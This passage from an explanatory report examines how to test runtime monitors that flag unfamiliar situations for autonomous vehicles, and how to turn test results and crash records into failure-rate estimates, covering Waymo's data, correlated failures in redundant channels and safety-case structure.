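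| Types tested, all detected | 95% upper limit on the share of types missed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even these limits are valid only if the tester drew the types at random from the unknown types that the vehicle will meet. No one can do that, because the withheld types are ones that somebody has already thought of, and these may be easier to detect than the rest. A share of types also differs from a share of encounters, since some types will occur far more often than others.

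A developer can get closer to real unknowns by splitting its data by date. It would train the ensemble and set the threshold using only data from before, say, 2024, then test the monitor on every category that first appeared in the fleet's records afterwards. Those categories were unknown to the developer at the cut-off. E-scooters, for example, would have been a good test for a system trained on recordings from before they arrived. The method still favours noticeable categories, because people have to spot a new category in the records before they can test the monitor on it.

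Finally, the result belongs to the version tested, because disagreement can shrink when a developer installs larger networks, as Kirsch found.

### Predicting when a simulated car will leave the road

Few driving trials meet all of these conditions, but some come close to meeting several. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) is an older, encouraging example. It tested whether disagreement could predict that a simulated car was about to leave its lane. The driving system was DAVE-2, a small neural network from NVIDIA that converts camera images directly into steering. The researchers trained it on more than 32,000 images of driving in sunshine.

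The test contained 265 failures. Some occurred in weather or light that was absent from the networks' training data, such as rain, fog, snow and darkness. Others occurred in sunshine, with networks that earlier researchers had deliberately made faulty. Grewal and colleagues divided the run-up to each failure into one-second periods and checked each for an alarm. They cite three seconds as enough warning to avoid a failure at the car's speed of 30 mph. Precision in the table is the share of alarms that were correct.

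| Monitor | Failures predicted 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |

SelfOracle is a separate network that learns to reconstruct ordinary camera images and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty. It never uses the driving network, which may explain why it did badly when that network was at fault.

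The ensemble of 50 predicted every failure three seconds ahead in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, but only 70% of failures that early in milder rain, fog and snow. The averages obscure this difference. Extreme weather is easy to detect as unfamiliar because it changes nearly the whole image. The ensembles were also fast on an ordinary desktop processor, where five networks needed 2.5 milliseconds per image and 50 needed 17.7, but a modern driving system uses far larger networks than DAVE-2.

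Grewal and colleagues followed part of the stricter protocol. They fitted a statistical distribution to the disagreement in normal driving and derived the thresholds from it, without using the failures. But they tried five threshold levels and reported each method at the level that worked best on the test. The ensembles did well at every level, so this choice probably helped them less than it helped Monte Carlo dropout. The evaluation also included only three simulations of normal driving, which provide little evidence that the false alarm rate is low.

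The 265 failures covered few kinds of novelty. If we count darkness, rain, fog and snow as four types and ignore their combinations, detecting all four gives an upper limit of 53% on the share of types missed. The four types included no new road users or kinds of behaviour. The monitor also scored images from existing simulations, so no alarm triggered a fallback.

### Predicting what other road users will do

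The unknown in Tempe was a person's goal, so evidence about networks that predict movement is more relevant than evidence about steering. In *Stochasticity in Motion*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024) tested ensembles of three such networks on nuScenes, a dataset recorded on real streets. Each network predicts several possible future paths for a road user from their recent path and a map of the lanes. The error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of five predictions.

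On the original recordings, the correlation between total uncertainty and error was at most 0.39, so uncertainty accounted for at most about 15% of the variation in error. For disagreement alone, the correlation was at most 0.28. Individual members' uncertainty estimates were more informative than the disagreement between members in five of the seven ensembles and less informative in the other two, so a monitor for this task should use both.

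Distelzweig and colleagues created unfamiliar situations by altering the recordings. They reversed or shuffled the target vehicle's past positions, blanked out half of every vehicle's history, or deleted three-quarters of the lanes. Errors rose, and in most of the altered sets the correlation between uncertainty and error fell. The uncertainty estimate therefore tended to become a less reliable warning in the situations where a developer would want one.

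Disagreement rose for the altered recordings. In every set except the blanked-out one, the median altered recording produced more disagreement than three-quarters of the original ones. But a threshold at that three-quarters mark would flag a quarter of ordinary traffic and could miss nearly half of the altered recordings. Distelzweig and colleagues call disagreement the best of their measures for detecting unfamiliar scenarios. They may be right, but it is not yet good enough for an alarm.

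The most useful finding for developers is that an ensemble of three different network designs gave more reliable uncertainty estimates than its individual members in every altered set. Ensembles of three copies of one design did so less consistently, presumably because copies are more likely to make the same mistake.

The alterations imitate faulty sensors and maps. A reversed path is physically odd, unlike the path of a pedestrian crossing midblock, so the results probably overstate how well disagreement would reveal an unforeseen goal.

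Newer work has concentrated on making the stated uncertainty accurate on average. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares Monte Carlo dropout with deep ensembles on motorway traffic and adjusts both by conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses a separate set of examples to enlarge or shrink the predicted region until it contains the true path at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The rate holds for new traffic only if that traffic resembles the examples. An assessor should therefore not accept a conformal guarantee as evidence about scenarios missing from the examples.

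### Finding strange objects on the road

The most established tests are for unfamiliar objects. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, describes five sets of images and one set of 3D scans in which a system must mark the pixels or points that belong to unexpected objects. One of the image sets, Fishyscapes, combines artificial scenes with real photographs. These benchmarks usually set each method's threshold so that it finds 95% of the anomalous pixels, then measure what share of ordinary pixels it flags by mistake. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists these false-positive rates for several methods, and the rates for three of them show how much the results depend on the choice of test.

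| Method | Fishyscapes Static (artificial) | Fishyscapes Lost & Found (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, 2017 | 23.31% | 10.36% |
| Meta-OoD, 2021 | 13.57% | 37.69% |
| RPL, 2023 | 0.85% | 2.52% |

Maximum softmax, the simplest monitor, flags a pixel when the network gives no class a high probability. Meta-OoD beat it on the artificial scenes but raised more than three times as many false alarms on the real ones. A developer who had tested only on the artificial scenes would have chosen the worse monitor for the real ones. RPL did far better on both, so monitors have improved. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 2.52% in an image of two million pixels means about 50,000 wrongly flagged pixels, and the system needs further processing to determine which of them matter.

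Judged by the stricter protocol, the benchmarks have two weaknesses. Testers must already know where the anomalies are to find the threshold that detects 95% of anomalous pixels, and developers won't know this on the road. The anomalies have also become familiar. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still compares methods on Fishyscapes and other public sets that researchers have used for years. Even a team that keeps the test images out of its training data knows what kind of object to expect and which earlier methods succeeded. The survey also notes that some labelled anomalies, such as children and bicycles, may be common in traffic. An assessor should treat a good benchmark score as some evidence about loose cargo on a road, but as very little evidence about unfamiliar behaviour.

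### Comparing a monitor with simpler signals

A monitor can score well for an uninteresting reason. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) examined monitors that read a driving network's internal activity instead of comparing ensemble members in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, but the same method can be used to test disagreement monitors. One of the networks, VAD, plans a car's path directly from camera images. They counted its plan as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from a human driver's path, or would have hit a road user that the human avoided. VAD failed in 31% of the 5,119 frames tested.

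Each monitor's score was the probability that the monitor would rate a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

| Information available to the monitor | Score |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the internal activity for the front camera | 0.500 |
| Novelty of the internal bird's-eye view | 0.526 |
| Internal planning activity, after training on past failures | 0.844 |
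| Car's own motion, navigation command and planned path, after training on past failures | 0.900 |
| The previous two rows combined | 0.890 |

The novelty scores were almost useless for this planner, because the frames that looked least like the training data were not the ones on which it failed. Novelty did better for a second network, which maps lanes, with a score of 0.729 from the bird's-eye view. A developer therefore can't assume that a novelty monitor that works for one component will work for another.

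In tests by Advani and colleagues, the monitor with access to the planning activity did well, but a simpler one that used only the car's motion, command and planned path did better. Adding the planning activity to the simpler monitor brought no measurable benefit. The definition of failure uses the planned path, which could explain some of this result. But the simpler monitor also did better at predicting contact with the edge of the road, which depends on a map it had no access to, and the two did about equally well at predicting that the car would pass within a metre of someone.

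A monitor can also score highly by recognising a difficult manoeuvre. Advani and colleagues tested how well monitors predicted whether the plan's final heading would differ from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. The navigation command alone scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. An assessor should therefore ask for scores within each type of manoeuvre, and for a comparison between the ensemble and the simplest signals, such as speed or one network's own confidence.

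The monitors with the best scores had learned from thousands of examples of failure. They are likely to be useful for recurring problems, but as with any test set, a developer can't include failures from a scenario that nobody has identified. The tests also compared plans with recordings, so they didn't measure what would happen if the car followed a bad plan.

### Checking an output against known geometry

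Aviation researchers have encountered the same weakness in monitors that rely on a network's own uncertainty estimates. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) studies a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway from camera images. The paper warns that such uncertainty estimates will be inaccurate outside normal conditions, and that the aircraft could then be "confidently misguided by the neural network".

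Its remedy adapts a method from satellite navigation. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether all the signals fit one position, and raise an alarm if they don't. A landing system could check whether there is a viewpoint from which the runway's known shape would match the corners found by the network. This can expose an error even when every member of an ensemble makes it, because the runway's dimensions don't come from the network.

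This check works only where there is a fixed reference, and an error that happens to fit the geometry would still pass. Road vehicles can make some similar checks, such as whether a tracked object has moved in a physically possible way. In Tempe, such a check might have flagged a "vehicle" that moved sideways across the lanes at walking pace. There is no comparable check for what a pedestrian intends to do next.

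## How to turn test results into a failure rate

To approve a vehicle, an assessor usually has to compare it with human drivers or with a limit, such as the EU regulation's indicative one death per ten million hours. Either comparison needs a failure rate, the number of harmful events per mile or hour of driving. Coverage percentages, missing mass and a monitor's score on withheld categories don't provide one. An assessor can estimate the rate by counting failures on the road or by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to harm. Counting needs fewer assumptions but takes an enormous amount of driving.

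### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability of failure, p, in every mile, and that the miles are independent. It completes n miles without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). The rule of three from the section on missing mass therefore works for miles as it does for scenarios, and a clean record gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3 / n. The limit rises with each failure:

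| Failures in n miles | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n |
| 1 | 4.7 / n |
| 2 | 6.3 / n |
| 3 | 7.8 / n |

Kalra and Paddock used this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, to estimate how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

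That is the easiest case because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate a fatality rate to within 20%, a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths. The table gives the miles needed for three kinds of claim at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
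| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". In the engineers' mailing-list discussion that Koopman joined, one participant accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years, and 275 million miles would take about five months. This is a fair objection to the time estimates, but a fleet of 100,000 cars is a commercial release, so developers would get the evidence only after they had decided to release the cars.

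### Ultra-reliable software

Butler and Finelli and, in a separate paper, Littlewood and Strigini had already reached a similar conclusion in 1993 about software in aircraft and other critical systems. A common target for civil aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for a thousand running in parallel.

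Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about a one-half chance of running for another t hours without failing, if the assessor started with no knowledge of the failure rate. An assessor who wants to be confident about a much longer period needs evidence besides the test.

Demonstrating a low enough failure rate is more feasible for road vehicles. Showing that they meet the EU's indicative limit would take 30 million failure-free hours, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. No developer can drive that far before release, but a large fleet could eventually do so in service.

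### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference can combine road tests with other evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare or absent, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result mostly by choosing a convenient prior.

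*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the vehicle meets its engineering goal. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal, ε. Let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a failure, the least favourable prior puts all of θ at ε itself, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, because a vehicle that only just fails the requirement is the hardest to expose. The guaranteed confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then approximately

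θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Take p as RAND's human fatality rate and ε as a hundredth of it. Solving for 95% confidence gives:

| Prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor with 50% prior confidence needs almost the same distance as under the rule of three, and one with 90% prior confidence needs about a quarter of that distance.

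A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. The method also needs a floor, which is the lowest failure rate physically possible given such things as tyre failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest 10⁻¹⁵ per mile as an example. With that floor and 90% prior confidence, their theorem requires about 1.6 billion miles if one death has occurred. Under the least favourable prior for this case, a vehicle that met its goal would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that it missed the goal.

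If the assessor can justify a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, the requirement falls to about 500 million miles. Such an argument is plausible because a speeding lorry can hit even a perfect car waiting at a red light. A developer therefore needs to settle the floor before the first fatal crash, when nobody yet knows which value would help.

The prior confidence can come from simulation, from verifying safety subsystems, or from the record of similar products that passed similar checks. Zhao and colleagues emphasize simple subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because such subsystems may not need machine learning and engineers can verify them by established methods. They warn against basing a safety claim on an extrapolation of the falling rate at which safety drivers take over, although that trend helps a company plan.

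Unknown scenarios limit how much weight an assessor should give this evidence. Verification compares a subsystem with its requirements, so a braking function with no requirement for pedestrians between junctions could pass every check. A simulator likewise includes only what its programmers put into it. The operating record of comparable products is better evidence because it includes situations their developers overlooked, but few driverless fleets have operated long enough to have such a record. A prior confidence of 90% therefore needs a separate argument about what the verification could have missed.

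### Why miles in service are special

Ordinary driving exposes a vehicle to unknown scenarios at the rate they naturally occur, without anyone having to list them. If a hazardous situation occurs once in a million miles, a fleet that drives 100 million miles will meet it about 100 times. A failure rate calculated from those miles therefore includes both known and unknown scenarios in proportion to how often they occur.

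Crash counts also avoid one weakness of missing-mass estimates, which need a classifier that can recognise new categories. A dented door or an injured cyclist is evident regardless of how the software labelled the situation. But a crash rate cannot be used to identify which scenarios remain unseen, or to detect a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone.

The second weakness appeared in May 2026. *Data*, a news article about Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix, reports that the company paused freeway service in several cities to fix how its cars behaved around construction sites. Federal records listed no Waymo incident related to freeway construction in Phoenix.

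### The largest driverless record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to RAND's 275 million, although the record includes crashes and at least one death. Waymo publishes the comparison with human drivers itself:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
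|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The serious-injury figure corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The smallest improvement was for injuries in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

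Waymo must report even minor contacts to the federal regulator, while many human drivers never report a crash, so the company focuses its comparison on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. It takes the human figures from police records in the counties where its cars drive, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For the injury benchmark, it also adds an estimate for the 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It counts every crash in which its vehicle was in traffic and made contact, regardless of who was at fault.

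Some differences remain. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. When it cannot get a police report in time, it lists the crash's severity as unknown, which could hide a serious injury.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made an independent check. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to December 2024. The researchers read the crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's name on the car. If two of the three did not agree, all three discussed the case.

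They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. This is 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where there were only two crashes.

The independent check did not confirm every part of Waymo's case. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo later reported 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists, a ratio of 0.14, which is below that interval. The two figures don't directly conflict, because they cover different periods and Waymo's counts only crashes with injuries, but the independent data don't support so large a reduction. Teoh and colleagues also note that about half the Waymo vehicles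 in their 64 crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The airbag figures are useful here because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to the human benchmark because it includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. It also reports Koopman's argument that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases and minor incidents.

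Waymo partly answers the first criticism with an analysis of insurance claims over 25 million miles, made with the insurer Swiss Re, that compared its cars with recent human-driven models. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those models, almost as large a gap as with all human-driven cars, so old cars don't seem to explain much of the advantage. Distracted and drunk drivers may explain more, and the comparison would not satisfy Great Britain's draft principles, which take a careful and competent driver as the standard. Koopman's criticism still applies, because an average can improve while a particular hazard remains.

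Outsiders can't repeat the exercise for most other companies because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, the institute's president, says current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### Updates, new cities and rare deaths

Waymo's total combines many software releases. The company defends this as normal in vehicle safety research and points out that recent miles make up most of the total. Both points are reasonable for judging whether its service has reduced crashes, but an assessor has to decide about the next release, and the pooled rate could hide a change for the worse. Waymo added 50 million miles between its last two reports. At its average rate, that distance would produce about 0.6 serious crashes. A release twice as dangerous would produce about 1.1,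 and the counts would be too small to tell the two apart.

Zhao and colleagues extend their method to changed systems by asking for a joint prior belief about the old and new failure rates. An assessor who can show that an update probably left the vehicle no worse may count part of the earlier evidence towards the new version. Showing this requires an argument about what changed, which is hard to make for a retrained network because its behaviour can shift in situations nobody meant to affect.

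A new city raises the same problem. Human drivers in Waymo's San Francisco benchmark have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, so the roads themselves differ more than threefold. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of its cities, and the rule of three shows how much each clean record is worth:

| City | Driverless miles | 95% upper limit, serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
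|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record is convincing in Los Angeles, but its record in Atlanta does not rule out a vehicle more dangerous than a human driver, even though Waymo correctly reports a 100% reduction there. Teoh and colleagues likewise caution that their results may not apply to future locations or other companies.

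Deaths are rarer still. The article on Phoenix reports one in the federal crash data for June 2025 to May 2026, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and was hit by another car. Those data cover only part of the 271.3 million miles, so they don't give a total for all of them. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper limit would be 3 / 271.3 million, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is no better than RAND's human rate of 1.09. One fatal crash would raise the limit to 1.7, and two would raise it to 2.3. The comparison is only rough, because the human rate counts deaths on all roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

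An assessor could use the large reduction in serious injuries as indirect evidence about deaths. This is sensible where both have the same causes, such as speeding or running a red light. The inference might fail for an unknown scenario, for instance one that rarely occurs but is usually fatal.

### What a monitor contributes

When counting takes too long, an engineer can break the failure rate into factors and estimate each separately. The matter of interest here is harm in unknown scenarios that a monitor fails to prevent:

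Rate of unprevented harm = (unknown encounters per hour) × (chance of a harmful action in such an encounter) × (chance of no alarm, given a harmful action)

The formula assumes that every alarm comes in time and that the fallback works. Suppose the vehicle meets an unknown scenario once per 10,000 hours, acts harmfully in a tenth of them, and gets no alarm in 6% of those cases:

1/10,000 × 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.0000006 per hour, or 6 per 10 million hours

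All three figures are illustrative. The first corresponds to a missing mass of one in 3.6 million ten-second scenarios. The third roughly equals the share of collision courses that the corrected gridworld monitor missed, and there is no guarantee that a monitor on a street would do as well.

| Chance of no alarm, given a harmful action | Unprevented harmful actions per 10 million hours |
|---|---|
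| 0.06, as in the gridworld | 6 |
| 0.22, the 95% limit after a monitor detects all 12 withheld types | 22 |
| 0.6 | 60 |
| 1, if the monitor does not react to the unknown at all | 100 |

If one in ten of these actions kills somebody, the first row implies 0.6 deaths per 10 million hours, which is within the EU's indicative limit of one. The second row implies 2.2 and the last 10. Approval could therefore depend entirely on a number the developer has barely measured.

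A given percentage error in any factor has the same effect on the result, but the last factor is the hardest to estimate. The vehicle in the example has about 100 unknown encounters in a million hours. All of them help to estimate the second factor, but only the ten or so that lead to a harmful action help to estimate the last.

An assessor should ask for the alarm rate among harmful actions only, because the alarm rate across all unknown encounters does not determine the last factor, the share of harmful actions that occur without an alarm. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 940 of 1,000 unknown encounters, and the vehicle acts harmfully in 100 of the 1,000. If the 60 missing alarms are spread evenly, six of them coincide with harmful actions and the last factor is 0.06. If all 60 coincide with harmful actions, it is 0.6. The second case is quite possible for an ensemble that raises an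 alarm when its members disagree, because an error that all members share leads to a wrong action while keeping them in agreement.

Splitting the rate into factors saves little driving unless testers can stage unfamiliar encounters instead of waiting for them. To show at 95% confidence that the last factor is no higher than 0.06, a developer needs 49 harmful actions, all with an alarm. At one harmful action per 100,000 hours, this takes 4.9 million hours. Applying the rule of three directly to the final rate of 6 per 10 million hours takes 5 million. Staging encounters would reduce the hours needed, but staged encounters are not a random sample of those on the road.

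Company logs can supply some of the evidence if they are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows each manoeuvre the driving software proposes or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions and fails twice in each way, but a coarse log would show only the total of four failures. They prove limits on what an assessor can claim with and without the missing detail, and find that even attempts to use coarse data cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

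The risk formula uses the monitor's miss rate among decisions that called for an intervention, not among all decisions. If a monitor missed two dangers in 50,000 decisions, and only 20 of those decisions called for an intervention, its miss rate is 10%.

It is hard to tell which interventions were necessary. The log records what followed when the monitor allowed a manoeuvre, but not what would have happened if the monitor hadn't made the car brake. A safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was needed. Salako and Muhammad describe using simulation to reconstruct the missing outcome, which introduces the simulator's assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

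### Channels that fail together

The driving software and its monitor form two channels, and the system fails only if both fail together. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Developers make the same kind of argument about two sets of sensors or two separately written programs. They need separate evidence of independence to justify this calculation, which is tempting because each channel's failure rate is easy to test.

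In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model that explains why even separately developed programs tend to fail together. Some demands are harder than others. Let d be the probability that a randomly chosen development team produces a program that fails on a particular demand. Two teams that never communicate both fail on it with probability d². Averaged over all demands, this gives:

P(both fail) = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

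The first term is the probability of joint failure we would expect if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more frequent than that, even though the teams had no contact with each other.

In a study published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately developed programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem, and each version was run on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and on a few cases eight failed at once. Joint failures were far more common than chance would produce, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Student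 programs are an imperfect stand-in for industrial ones, but the experiment showed that separate development is not enough to make failures independent.

An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that two channels each fail on 10% of the hardest 1% of demands and on 0.01% of the rest, and that their failures are independent for demands of equal difficulty.

One channel fails: 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.001099

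Independence predicts that both fail: 0.001099² ≈ 0.0000012

Both actually fail: 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0001

Joint failures occur about once in 10,000 demands, which is about 83 times as often as the once in 830,000 expected if the channels failed independently. The second channel is still worth having, since it makes failure 11 times rarer than with one channel, although independence would have made it 910 times rarer.

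Comparing the channels' outputs would hardly reveal the problem. In the example, exactly one channel fails on about 20 of every 10,000 demands, compared with 22 if the failures were independent. When both channels make the same error, their outputs agree, so an engineer might mistake rare disagreement for proof that both are reliable.

### Redundant sensors

Developers use this kind of argument for cars with two perception systems, for instance one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. If each system misses a dangerous object once in 10,000 hours and the misses are independent, both miss one together once in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, the developer could test each system for about 30,000 hours instead of testing the combination for 300 million. If joint misses were 83 times as frequent as independence implies, as in the example, they would occur once in 1.2 million hours,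 and testing each system separately for 30,000 hours would not reveal the difference.

The developers' reply is that cameras and radar are far more different than two programs written from one specification. Low sun blinds a camera but not a radar, while a metal plate may confuse a radar but not a camera. The theory allows for this. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to channels built by different methods, each with its own hard demands, and showed that joint failures can then be even rarer than independence predicts. The result depends on how far the hard demands overlap. Keeping the failure rates from the example:

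| Overlap between the two channels' hardest 1% of demands | Joint failures per million demands | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83 times as many |
| One-tenth | 10 | 8 times as many |
| None | 0.2 | About one-sixth as many |

Even a small overlap produces most of the joint failures. Heavy snow, for example, can degrade cameras and lidar together.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, researchers at the automated driving company Mobileye, anticipated this objection in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They require only that joint failures be at most c times as frequent as independence predicts, for some modest number c, rather than full independence. This claim is better because engineers can test it by collecting recordings in snow, spray or glare and counting how often both systems miss the same object.

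But they can do this only for difficult conditions that they have identified. Butler and Finelli pointed out in 1993 that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, because joint failures are too rare to count. An unknown scenario that makes both systems fail would not appear in the recordings, so c could be much larger than the value estimated from the tests. An assessor can reasonably give a developer credit for using different sensors in the conditions tested, and use a higher c for all other conditions.

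Using different sensors also doesn't protect against errors in anything the sensors share, such as training labels or, as in Tempe, the software that predicts what people will do.

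## How to assemble the safety case and keep it valid in service

Coverage figures, missing-mass estimates, monitor tests and failure rates each leave some safety questions unanswered, so a developer has to combine them in one argument, called the safety case. The new UN rules require a safety case and safe fallback manoeuvres, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. The safety case also needs measures that protect people when the software fails to detect an unfamiliar situation, and a way to find out when a claim stops being true in service.

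### A worked safety case for unknown obstacles

Eilers and colleagues sketch a safety case for their gridworld agent in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that splits a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Their top claim is that the remaining risk of hitting obstacles is low enough. The same steps work for a driverless taxi.

The claim has to be one that evidence could contradict. Suppose the developer claims that obstacles of types missing from its list will cause no more than one death per ten million hours. "The risk from unknown obstacles is acceptably low" would be too vague. The rate in this example equals the EU regulation's whole indicative limit, but a real developer should reserve most of that limit for known hazards.

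The context defines the claim's scope: town streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, no snow, one software version, and a dated list of obstacle types. The list is dated so that adding a type later doesn't change what the claim means.

The argument has four steps. Unknown obstacles are rare, the vehicle avoids most of them anyway, the monitor raises a timely alarm in most of the remaining cases, and the fallback then prevents harm. The illustrative figures in the previous section, including a 6% chance of no alarm and one death per ten unprevented harmful actions, gave 0.6 deaths per ten million hours with a perfect fallback. If the fallback fails after 5% of alarms, the share of harmful actions that nothing prevents is

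0.06 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 0.107

On the same figures, ten million hours contain 100 harmful actions, so the vehicle would cause 100 × 0.107 × 0.1 = 1.07 deaths, and the claim now narrowly fails.

Each step needs evidence, and each piece of evidence has at least one defeater, a specific reason why it might not support the claim.

| Evidence | What it supports | Defeater it leaves open | What can answer the defeater |
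|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the list | The vehicle handles the obstacle types the developer knows | The list omits a type | Scenarios from the assessor and from other fleets; a missing-mass estimate |
| Missing-mass estimate | Unknown types are rare | The recordings come from other places, or the classifier filed new types under old names | A new count in the area of use; a test with a deleted category |
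| Monitor test on withheld types | Alarms come in time | The withheld types were easy, or all ensemble members share an error | Types chosen by the assessor; a check that does not use the ensemble |
| Fallback tests | An alarm leads to a safe outcome | Stopping is dangerous in some places | Tests in those places; more than one kind of fallback |
| Failure rate from driving | Harm of all kinds is rare | The software or the city has changed, or there are too few miles | Separate counts for each version and city during a staged release |

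Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that some measurements suit a component and others suit the whole system. In this safety case, the claim is about road deaths, but the monitor's detection rate describes one component. Only the argument connects the two, and an error in it can make good evidence irrelevant.

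Eilers and colleagues sort defeaters by the part of the safety case they undermine. The context may be wrong, for instance because the description of the operating environment is incomplete. The evidence may be weak, because tests can hardly cover unknown corner cases. Or the inference may fail, because the developer has not addressed every cause of error. In the taxi's case, the four steps leave out deaths caused by the fallback itself, such as in a rear-end crash after a needless stop. This omission is a defeater of the inference, and more data for any of the four steps would not fix it.

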